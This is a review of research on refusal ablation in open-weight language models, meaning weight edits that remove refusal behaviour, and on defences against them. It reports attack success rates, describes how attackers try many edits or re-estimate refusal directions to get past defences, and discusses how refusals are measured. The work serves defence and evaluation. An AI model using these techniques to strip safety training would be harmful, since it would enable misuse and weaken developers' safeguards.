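These results don't show that newer models resist refusal removal. In each of the four larger pairs, at least one method left the newer model refusing no more than the older one. Some of the increases also reflect a higher starting point, since three of the newer models refused 13 to 18 points more than their predecessors before any edit. The newer Mistral model refused 18 points more than the older one before the edits, but about as much after them.

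The two unedited OLMo models refused almost equally often, but the direction-based edits left far more refusal in the newer one. The difference appeared both on public test prompts and on a separate set of requests for malicious code, and it was 32 points when scored by a second judge model. Something about the newer release makes its refusals harder to remove with direction-based edits, although the optimised edit removed most of them.

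An attacker can try all the methods and keep the best result. After the edit that worked best on it, no model refused more than 27% of the prompts. The lowest refusal rates in each row, with the older model first, are 3.9% and 14.0% for Qwen, 26.6% and 0.6% for Gemma, 3.6% and 10.8% for OLMo, 3.7% and 4.0% for Mistral, and 4.7% and 18.0% for the small pair. A determined attacker can get refusals lower still. Young tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less often than the study's best edited version. One published version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts.

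### How far the comparison can be trusted

Young ran each search once for the larger pairs. On the small pair, a second run with different random choices changed the refusal rate for all ten combinations of model and method, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. In the first run, the newer small model appeared to keep 14 points more refusal after the optimised edit, but there was no difference in the second run.

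If the larger models vary as much, two releases that are equally easy to edit could differ by 26 points by chance. Only 5 of the 16 comparisons on the larger pairs exceeded that. If runs instead vary less when the refusal rate is close to 0% or 100%, which is also a reasonable assumption, the average OLMo increase for direction-based methods was the only main comparison in the study that clearly stood out from chance. The results for optimised edits are the least certain, because each larger model has only one such edit. Another person's edit of Qwen3.8-27B, made with the same method and its default options, refused 26.4% of the prompts, compared with 40.4% for Young's.

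The choice of prompts can reverse a result. Direction-based edits left 5 points more refusal in the newer Gemma model than in the older one overall, but the whole increase came from the 200 malicious-code requests, which Young had compiled. The newer model kept 49 points more refusal on those requests and 7 points less on the 772 public prompts.

A model can also look resistant because an edit doesn't fit its architecture, even if its safety training is no better. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can undo part of the edit. In the two-number example from the previous section, the edited matrix added (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8). If the model then multiplies the two numbers by 1 and 2, the addition becomes (−0.32, 0.48), whose component along that direction is 0.6 × (−0.32) +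 0.8 × 0.48 ≈ 0.19. When Young corrected one of the methods for this rescaling, refusal fell by 3 to 20 points in all four models.

A single test can make a model look robust when it isn't. Removing the difference in means from the newer Gemma model left its refusal rate at 90.1%, slightly above where it started, but the optimised edit reduced the rate to 0.6%.

### How refusal counts go wrong

The simplest way to count refusals is to search each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Refusal ablation tools often do this while searching for a good edit. The method wrongly counts "I can't recommend this, but here is how it works" as a refusal, and it misses refusals that politely change the subject.

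Studies measure how well two methods of labelling agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On 40,824 full replies from Young's edited models, the keyword count and WildGuard gave the same label 71.7% of the time. The keyword count labelled 39.9% of the replies as refusals and WildGuard 31.5%, so they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.717 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.39. Kappa was 0.73 on the unedited models, so the edits seem to make keyword counts less reliable. An edited model may still write the disclaimers it learned in safety training and then answer the request.

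Agreement with human labels is a better test of a judge. Young cites results from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusals, in which kappa with human labels was 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for judge models fine-tuned for the task. WildGuard is clearly better than keyword matching but still makes many mistakes, and nobody, including Young, has yet checked it against human labels on edited models. Young found that a second judge model agreed with WildGuard at a kappa of 0.82, but this supports WildGuard's accuracy only if the two don't make the same errors.

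The measured refusal rate also depends on how much of the reply the judge reads. During the search, the software looked for keywords only in the first 100 tokens. Averaged over the 42 edited models, this keyword count was almost identical to WildGuard's, but on individual models the two differed by an average of 7 points, in both directions. When the keyword count covered the full reply, it was 8 points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because disclaimers often come late. A five-point difference between two edited models on a keyword count is therefore weak evidence that one refuses more than the other.

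Young capped even the full replies at 512 tokens. About two thirds of the non-refusals reached that limit, so a judge saw how the answer began but could not tell whether the model would have finished it. Young also turned off the models' reasoning mode. The work on reasoning models showed that a model can decide to refuse partway through its chain of thought, so the same edits might leave a different amount of refusal with reasoning on.

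### Why an answer is not always a useful answer

A model that stops refusing may still be unable to do the task. WildGuard checked replies from the larger edited models for refusals, and a second classifier judged 75% of the non-refusals to be harmful. The rest were presumably too vague, evasive or confused to be judged harmful.

In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) measured refusal and competence separately. They tested three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, on thirty legitimate security tasks (such as classifying a vulnerability or repairing insecure code), twenty ordinary tasks, and ten requests for misuse that a model ought to refuse. The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the three models. Unsafe compliance is the share of misuse requests for which the model wrote out some kind of procedure.

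| Change to the model | Security score | Security tasks refused | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 17% | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 11% | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 11% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.51 | 9% | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 0.83 | 0.13 |

Removing the refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised the security score only from 0.46 to 0.50. The unedited models had refused 17% of the security tasks, so turning all of those refusals into perfect answers would have raised the score to at most about 0.63. Most of the failures were on tasks that the models attempted and got wrong, which removing refusals does not fix.

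The exact figures are uncertain. The test used ten misuse requests and three models, and unsafe compliance rose from 3 replies out of 30 to 14. The measure also counts any procedure as unsafe compliance, whether or not it would work. In an earlier pilot with 26 prompts, removing the refusal direction lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12. The unedited 3-billion-weight model scored 0.61 in the pilot and 0.39 in the main test, so the choice of prompts could easily explain a change of 0.04 in the average.

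It is also odd that removing four directions left unsafe compliance unchanged, since other researchers found that removing more directions disables more refusals. David and Gervais estimated their directions from only 24 prompts, so those four may have been inaccurate.

Fine-tuning on security tasks helped much more, but the training examples covered the same kinds of task as the test, and fixed rules scored the answers. The models may partly have learned to write answers in a form that scores well under those rules. When David and Gervais ran the code for four of the repair tasks, the fine-tuned model passed two, and the unedited model and the one without its refusal direction each passed one.

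Two studies that Young cites also suggest that a model may answer poorly even when it no longer refuses. In one, code models with their refusals removed agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but their size limited how often they succeeded. In the other, researchers trained models to refuse harmless subjects and then jailbroke them, which reduced the accuracy of the answers by up to 92%. Harmless subjects suit this test because anyone can check the answers.

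A very capable edited model that still refuses a third of harmful requests may be more dangerous than a small one that answers them all. Assessors have to test how useful a model is, using tasks with checkable answers. To estimate how much ability a refusal hides, they should first measure how well the model does on similar tasks that it doesn't refuse.

### Which abilities the model has lost

Software that searches for an edit needs a quick way to detect damage to the model. A common choice is first-token divergence, which measures how far the edit has changed the probabilities for the first token of a reply, averaged over harmless prompts. It takes only one step of generation per prompt, but it can miss damage that appears later in the reply. For example, the original and edited models may both begin a reply to a programming question with "Here", but the edited model may get a variable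 name wrong fifty tokens later.

Young compared first-token divergence with scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and programming. Most edits did little harm. The average score of each of the 42 main edited models changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. First-token divergence did not predict which models lost the most, with a rank correlation of −0.03 (0 means no relationship). In the worst case, the edit that corrected for rescaling in the newer Gemma model stayed within the first-token limit but lowered the average score by 21 points and the score on one programming test by 53.

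A better measure covers the whole reply. The tester takes the original model's replies to harmless prompts and computes

divergence = average over all tokens of [log P(token | original model) − log P(token | edited model)]

In the main edited models, the divergence from the original ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 per token. Small values add up over a long text. At 0.1 per token, the edited model is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times less likely than the original to write a particular 200-token reply, though it may write a different one that is just as good. Divergence had a correlation of −0.48 with ability, so models that had moved further from the original generally lost more ability, but measuring divergence can't replace testing abilities directly.

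### What else changes

An edit may also affect behaviour unrelated to refusal or ability. The main evidence is *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a draft by a single independent researcher that deserves some caution. It compares a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model with an edited version of each. All four models read identical briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and bet on whether each share would rise or fall over the next week. They did this for 18 weeks, with five repetitions, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The unedited models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

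The edited Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. The difference remained in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market doesn't fully explain it. Neither edited model predicted prices better than its original. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's stated confidence fell by 0.008 and Qwen's rose by 0.109. Both edited models used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions.

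Fafuła predicted the shift towards optimism before collecting the data, so that finding is more credible than the others. A second prediction, about low confidence, failed. Fafuła also checked that the edited models still followed the required format, but those checks were easy to pass and wouldn't reveal a loss of reasoning ability.

The draft attributes the shift to removing the refusal direction, but it did not test a random edit of similar strength, so any comparable change to the weights might have had the same effect. Both edited models came from one publisher, whose exact procedure isn't fully public, and the study used one task in one language. The results are good evidence that these two edited models make different decisions from their originals, but weaker evidence about refusal ablation in general.

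The edited Gemma model in the study came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions. Fafuła noticed this by comparing the processed prompts token by token, discarded the results and ran that model again. Anyone comparing an original model with a downloaded edit should first check that both receive exactly the same tokens, because differences in their outputs may otherwise come from the template.

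Users want some of the side effects. In Young's tests, refusals of harmless prompts fell significantly in 41 of the 42 main edited models. But removing refusals doesn't remove other tendencies from training. Young cites a study in which edited models kept a bias about Taiwan that depended on the script the question was written in.

### What a sound test would include

Young recommends that audits of a model's resistance use at least one direction-based and one optimised method, and run each at least twice. The held-out prompts should come from more than one source, and at least two judges should label the replies. Auditors should also repeat the comparison at more than one limit on divergence, and measure abilities and whole-reply divergence in every edited model. Repeating the searches takes little compute, since 31 of the searches on the larger models took about 18 hours in total on a single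 GPU.

People should then label a sample of the replies on which the judges disagree. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within about 6 percentage points. People should also label some replies on which the judges agree, because that is the only way to find errors the judges share.

### How widely edited models circulate

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and identified 11,598 as uncensored. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the uncensored models as unsuitable for some audiences.

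The models had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total. We can learn little about refusal ablation from this total, because the study counts any model that lacks safeguards as uncensored, regardless of why it lacks them. The most downloaded model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had 20 million downloads and was an original, unedited release. Download counts also don't show how many people use a model or what they use it for.

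The label "uncensored" doesn't show how often a model complies with unsafe requests either. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) summarises a separate study by Sokhansanj, who profiled 8,608 such models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. For someone assessing a particular open-weight model, it is more useful to check whether an edited copy already exists. Young's study found public versions with refusals removed for nine of its ten models, all except OLMo-2-32B.

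## Protecting released weights against refusal removal

A developer can protect released weights only once, while attackers can keep trying new edits. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, measured how much the extra tries help. They protected a Llama model of 8 billion weights with a defence called SEAM, then removed the refusal direction from one of its 32 layers at a time, at three strengths, for a total of 96 edits. A randomly chosen edit produced harmful answers to 4% of the requests in AdvBench, a public test set, but 96% of the requests got a harmful answer from at least one edit.

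Independent tries would give roughly this result, since a 4% success rate per try means at least one success on 1 − 0.96⁹⁶ ≈ 98% of requests. The attacker also doesn't need to keep 96 models. When Kuo and colleagues picked a single edit by its results on a separate set of requests, it worked on 84% of AdvBench. A developer who tests one arbitrary edit before release could therefore badly underestimate the attack.

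Most defences either train the model to keep refusing after an attacker deletes its refusal direction, or spoil the attacker's estimate of that direction.

### Training refusals to survive ablation

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) train a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is removed. Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and removes the direction from the hidden states during some training passes. In those passes, the model can learn to refuse only by relying on other information. The direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

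*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, which computes the refusal direction once in advance and removes it from randomly chosen layers and tokens. DeepRefusal selects each layer with probability one half, then each token within a selected layer with the same probability, so it ablates about a quarter of the hidden states. It also starts some training replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and trains the model to break off and refuse.

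Kuo and colleagues' own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates the weight edit instead. At each step, it computes a refusal direction for every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It then updates the original weights to make those answers less likely in the edited model.

The table gives the success rate of refusal ablation with and without each defence, as its developers measured it.

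| Defence | Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Llama-3 8B | 53.3% | 10.4% |
| ReFAT | Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| ReFAT | Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 18.8% |
| DeepRefusal | Llama-3 8B | 92.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepRefusal | Llama-2 7B | 90.4% | 36.9% |
| DeepRefusal | Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| ART | Gemma-3 1B | 93% | 49% |
| ART | Llama-3.1 8B | 99% | 65% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. ART looks weakest partly because Kuo and colleagues count a request as answered if any one of many edits succeeds.

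The gains come from ablating the refusal direction during training. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3 on the same data without ablation, the attack still succeeded 50.8% of the time. ReFAT needs only about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning, and it lowered Llama-3's score on the MMLU knowledge test slightly, from 65.9 to 65.2.

DeepRefusal depends heavily on its settings. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded 73.5% of the time when the ablation probability was 0.3 and 3.3% when it was 0.5, although the main test gives 0.2% for the 0.5 setting. Raising the probability also made the model refuse more harmless requests that merely sound risky, from 20% with no ablation to 28.5% at 0.5 and 49.5% when the method ablated everything. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time, and they found the recomputed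 direction unstable. The two papers therefore differ on whether to recompute the direction during training, and neither explains why the other's version works.

A model trained this way may still have a refusal direction, though a different one. Young cites a study of a model with 7 billion weights in which adversarial safety training moved the representation of refusal to an earlier layer without making it more complex. Brugere and colleagues object to all three defences because an attacker can estimate the direction again from other prompts, at another layer or at another token.

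The attacker may also have the unprotected model, if the developer released it earlier. Xie and colleagues tested this on circuit breakers, an older defence against jailbreaks that trains a model to divert the hidden states leading to harmful output. On Llama-3 8B, the attack succeeded 1.2% of the time when the removed direction was computed from the protected model and 48% when it was computed from the original model. On Llama-2 7B, the protected model's direction worked better, succeeding 66% of the time compared with 7.9% for the original's. A test using only one direction could therefore make the same defence look strong or weak, depending on which was used.

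### Longer refusals, aliases and decoys

Chat models usually refuse in their first few words and then stop. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to explain their refusals in full replies. The aim was to spread the refusal over the whole answer, so that it depends less on a single signal at the start. After refusal ablation, these models' refusal rates fell by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for the unprotected models.

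The paper tests the method on Llama-2 7B and two small Qwen2.5 models, and does not compare it with any other defence. It is also unclear how well longer refusals would resist an attacker who estimates the refusal direction at several token positions.

Other defences leave the refusals alone and mislead the attacker about where the refusal direction is. AMRA, introduced in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), replaces the refusal signal with random substitute patterns, called aliases, and adjusts the later layers that use the signal so that they can still detect it. In tests by Brugere and colleagues, AMRA greatly reduced the average harm that models did after refusal ablation. But it also damaged some models, and fewer than a fifth of one model's replies were coherent.

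*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) adds a strong false signal to the model's feed-forward networks. An attacker who averages the model's activations to find the refusal direction finds this decoy, and deleting it leaves the real refusal mechanism in place. The defence edits the weights directly and needs no fine-tuning, so a developer could add it to a finished model. Young reports that the defence cut the success rate of Heretic, a free program that automatically searches for an edit to remove refusals, from 88.7% to 18% on Llama-3 8B.

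Young warns that defences of this kind may lose their value if attackers stop estimating directions. Arbitrary-rank ablation, the optimised edit in Young's tests, already works without estimating a direction, so it is not obvious how a decoy direction would interfere with it. Young also mentions decoy hardening, which makes most of the model's answers to hazardous requests false, on the assumption that attackers will remove the refusals.

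### Making harmful and harmless prompts hard to separate

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, reduces the difference that the attacker measures. It defines the separability of the two groups of prompts along the refusal direction as

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

In the two-number example from the first section, the harmful prompts scored 3.4 and 6.2 along the refusal direction and the harmless ones −1.6 and 1.2. The means are 5 apart and each group has a variance of 1.4² = 1.96, so the separability is 25 / 3.92 ≈ 6.4. If training brought the means to within 0.2 of each other and left the variances unchanged, the separability would fall to 0.04 / 3.92 ≈ 0.01. The direction of such a small difference in means would depend mostly on which prompts the attacker happened to use.

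Each training step begins with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The software picks the 64 from each group that are easiest to tell apart, then adjusts a small set of added weights to make them harder to distinguish. This alone could destroy the model's ability to refuse, so the training also teaches the model to repeat the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless prompts. A further term trains it to refuse even when its reply begins with a phrase such as "Sure, here is".

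Brugere and colleagues checked whether this worked as intended on Llama-3.2 1B. Before training, the refusal direction separated unseen harmful and harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.997. Afterwards the AUC was 0.488, about as good as guessing. But another direction, which also accounts for the spread of the activations, still separated them with an AUC of 0.999. The model's activations therefore still distinguish the two groups, but not along the direction an attacker would find by simple averaging.

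An attacker might try removing this better direction instead. On the unprotected model, removing it raised the harm score to 0.395, on a scale from 0 (no compliance with harmful requests) to 1 (full compliance). On the protected models, the score reached 0.036. This suggests that the remaining direction mostly reflects what the prompts are about and has little effect on whether the model refuses.

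### A score that penalises broken models

A defence can lower the harm score by making the model useless, since a model that writes gibberish gives no dangerous advice. Brugere and colleagues therefore combine harm with measures of quality:

composite = (1 − average harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text. Directness is the share that address the question. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Only the worst of the three behaviour scores counts, so a low over-refusal rate can't offset incoherent replies.

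On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP's harm scores under the five attacks were 0.056, 0.052, 0.076, 0.171 and 0.022, an average of 0.0754. Its worst behaviour score was 0.936, for over-refusal, and its MMLU score did not fall. The composite is therefore (1 − 0.0754) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.865.

AMRA had a lower average harm of 0.063, but only 52.7% of its replies were direct, and it kept 84.8% of the original MMLU score. Its composite is (1 − 0.063) × 0.527 × 0.848 ≈ 0.42.

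| Defence on Qwen2.5 7B | Average harm | Worst behaviour score | Share of MMLU kept | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.075 | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| AMRA | 0.063 | 0.527 | 0.848 | 0.419 |
| None | 0.504 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.470 |

By this score, AMRA is worse than no defence. In one example, a model trained with it answered a harmless question about making a prop document with a repetitive fragment about "Document Number 001". Results also varied widely across AMRA's three training runs, so a developer might get a model much better or worse than the average.

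The formula contains a value judgement. It gives the unprotected model a higher score than AMRA, even though the unprotected model's average harm is eight times as high. A developer worried about catastrophic misuse might prefer a less capable model to a dangerous one, and would probably release neither. The separate scores are more useful than the composite for such a decision.

### Seven defences, five attacks, eight models

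Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each defence three times per model, using the defence's published default settings. The comparison used five attacks. Four edit the weights: removing the difference-in-means direction, a variant that also corrects for where harmless prompts lie along that direction, removing several directions found with a self-organising map, and Heretic. The fifth, prefilling, supplies the first words of the model's reply.

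Latent adversarial training, one of the defences in the table, disturbs a model's hidden states while teaching it to refuse. Booster was designed to protect against harmful fine-tuning. The worst-case composite uses the result of the most harmful attack instead of the average across attacks.

| Defence | Average harm | Composite | Worst-case composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
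| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP had the highest composite score on all eight models and the highest worst-case composite score on seven. On Mistral 7B, circuit breakers had a slightly higher worst-case score, but only about 62% of the model's replies were coherent. INSEP's worst result was on Phi-4, where the model refused about 22% of harmless requests.

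Yu and colleagues had used ReFAT to reduce the success of refusal ablation to between 10% and 21%, but in this comparison it did more harm on average than no defence. Brugere and colleagues tested mostly different models and let the attacker choose the best layer, which may explain part of the gap. They also trained all the defences themselves, so a setting that suits ReFAT's original models may have failed on the new ones.

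Much of INSEP's lead in the main comparison reflects default settings that the developers of the other defences had chosen for other models. When Brugere and colleagues tried about 100 versions of each of five defences on Qwen2.5 7B, the best composite score rose from 0.459 to 0.763 for circuit breakers, from 0.416 to 0.743 for AMRA and from 0.607 to 0.730 for ART. INSEP's best version scored 0.949, which is still considerably higher.

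Brugere and colleagues also did not test an attack that searches for a new refusal direction by training against the protected model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with unprotected models. They left out arbitrary-rank ablation and an attack that matches the full spread of harmful and harmless activations instead of only their averages. Their comparison does not include DeepRefusal, longer refusals or decoy directions as competing defences.

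The attacker's prompts came largely from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts, which could favour INSEP. In a smaller check with prompts from an unrelated collection, the harm score was still only 0.033, against 0.489 without the defence. INSEP was weaker when the attacker could choose among the last five token positions, with worst-case harm of 0.328 on Llama-3.2 1B. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced this to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps.

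No model in the comparison has more than 14 billion weights, so the results provide little evidence about the largest open-weight models. Brugere and colleagues describe INSEP as making attacks that estimate a direction harder, and do not claim that it stops every attacker.

### Harmful fine-tuning

An attacker can bypass all of these defences by training the model further on harmful requests and answers. This harmful fine-tuning takes more work than deleting a direction, but it can change any weight and doesn't depend on how the model represents refusal.

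Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks out of their main comparison but report a short test on Llama-3.2 1B. After 100 training steps, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. All seven defences were within 0.07 of the unprotected model, and four were worse than it. INSEP's protection against ablation therefore almost disappears if the attacker fine-tunes the model.

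Some defences, such as Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), target fine-tuning attacks. TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during the developer's own training. After several simulated steps, it measures whether the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer, then updates the original weights to make refusal after an attack more likely. In effect, it searches for weights that a short run of harmful fine-tuning won't turn into a harmful model.

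SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. A gradient shows how each weight affects a loss, and training lowers the loss by moving the weights against the gradient. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary text point in opposite directions. Suppose the two gradients were (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A step of −0.1 × (1, 0) would then lower the loss on harmful text and raise the loss on ordinary text by about the same amount. An attacker who taught the model to cause harm would therefore also make it less capable.

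Neither method was designed to stop an attacker who does no training. Kuo and colleagues tested both on Llama-3.1 8B against refusal ablation and against a fixed opening phrase. The table gives the attack success rates. For ablation, a request counts as answered if any of the 96 edits worked.

| Test set | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
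| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against ablation. TAR seems to have done better, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. For the same search on HarmBench, one table gives a success rate of 33% and another 77%. In a later comparison on BeaverTails, ablation succeeded against TAR 83% of the time instead of 26%. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, a loss that few developers would accept. Some of TAR's apparent safety may come from making the model less capable.

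That later comparison also included fine-tuning attacks and combinations of defences:

| Defence on Llama-3.1 8B | Success of harmful fine-tuning | Success of refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

The combination is the most balanced option in the table, but an attacker using ablation still gets answers to two thirds of the requests. Kuo and colleagues report that other researchers had already shown that small changes to the fine-tuning procedure could defeat TAR and SEAM. They conclude that a defence which suppresses harmful answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights will remain open to simple attacks.

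### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer can avoid that problem by using software to filter dangerous material, such as text on biological weapons, out of the pretraining data. Refusal ablation then exposes little dangerous knowledge, so an attacker has to teach the model the missing subject, which takes suitable text, computing power and enough expertise to check the result.

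*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data with text related to biological threats removed. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text over up to 10,000 steps, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The defences in Brugere and colleagues' short test failed after 100 steps, although that test measured willingness to answer, while *Deep Ignorance* measured knowledge.

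The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best when the information is hard to find. It protects less against an attacker who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them. It may also be less effective for more capable models, which can work out missing steps from general knowledge.

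Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. A developer can remove specialised work on dangerous pathogens and keep most of biology, but finding a software vulnerability uses much the same knowledge as fixing one. A filter strict enough to prevent misuse in cybersecurity would probably make the model a worse programmer. Any filter will also miss some dangerous text and discard some text that researchers need.

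Developers have to decide whether to filter the data before pretraining, the most expensive stage. Once a model is finished, they can only try to make it unlearn the material. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. Filtering and refusal training can also work together. Young cites a study of a 1.7-billion-weight model in which a full set of safety measures during pretraining gave the best resistance to refusal ablation.

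### Testing the worst case before release

Since no defence stops every attack, a developer also needs to know what the model could do if the defences failed. The developer cannot learn this by testing the released version with prompts, because an attacker will change the weights. Che and colleagues propose that evaluators tamper with the model themselves. They found that the success of these tampering attacks could predict how well unseen prompt attacks would work, usually erring on the high side.

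OpenAI did a test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using tasks that involved web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using hacking challenges. The fine-tuned model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that the company treats as high risk in these fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

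This approach doesn't depend on any defence working. If the most dangerous version a skilled team can build is still acceptable, removing the refusals matters much less. But the test measures only what that team achieved with the tools of its time, and attackers can add better training methods, search tools and supporting software for years afterwards.

A pre-release test should also include attacks that need little compute, because a model that resists fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to ablation. Kuo and colleagues recommend testing both. The tester should allow several tries per attack, estimate directions from both the original and the protected model, and check whether the answers are useful. Monitors that read activations may help protect the developer's own hosted version, but attackers can defeat these too.
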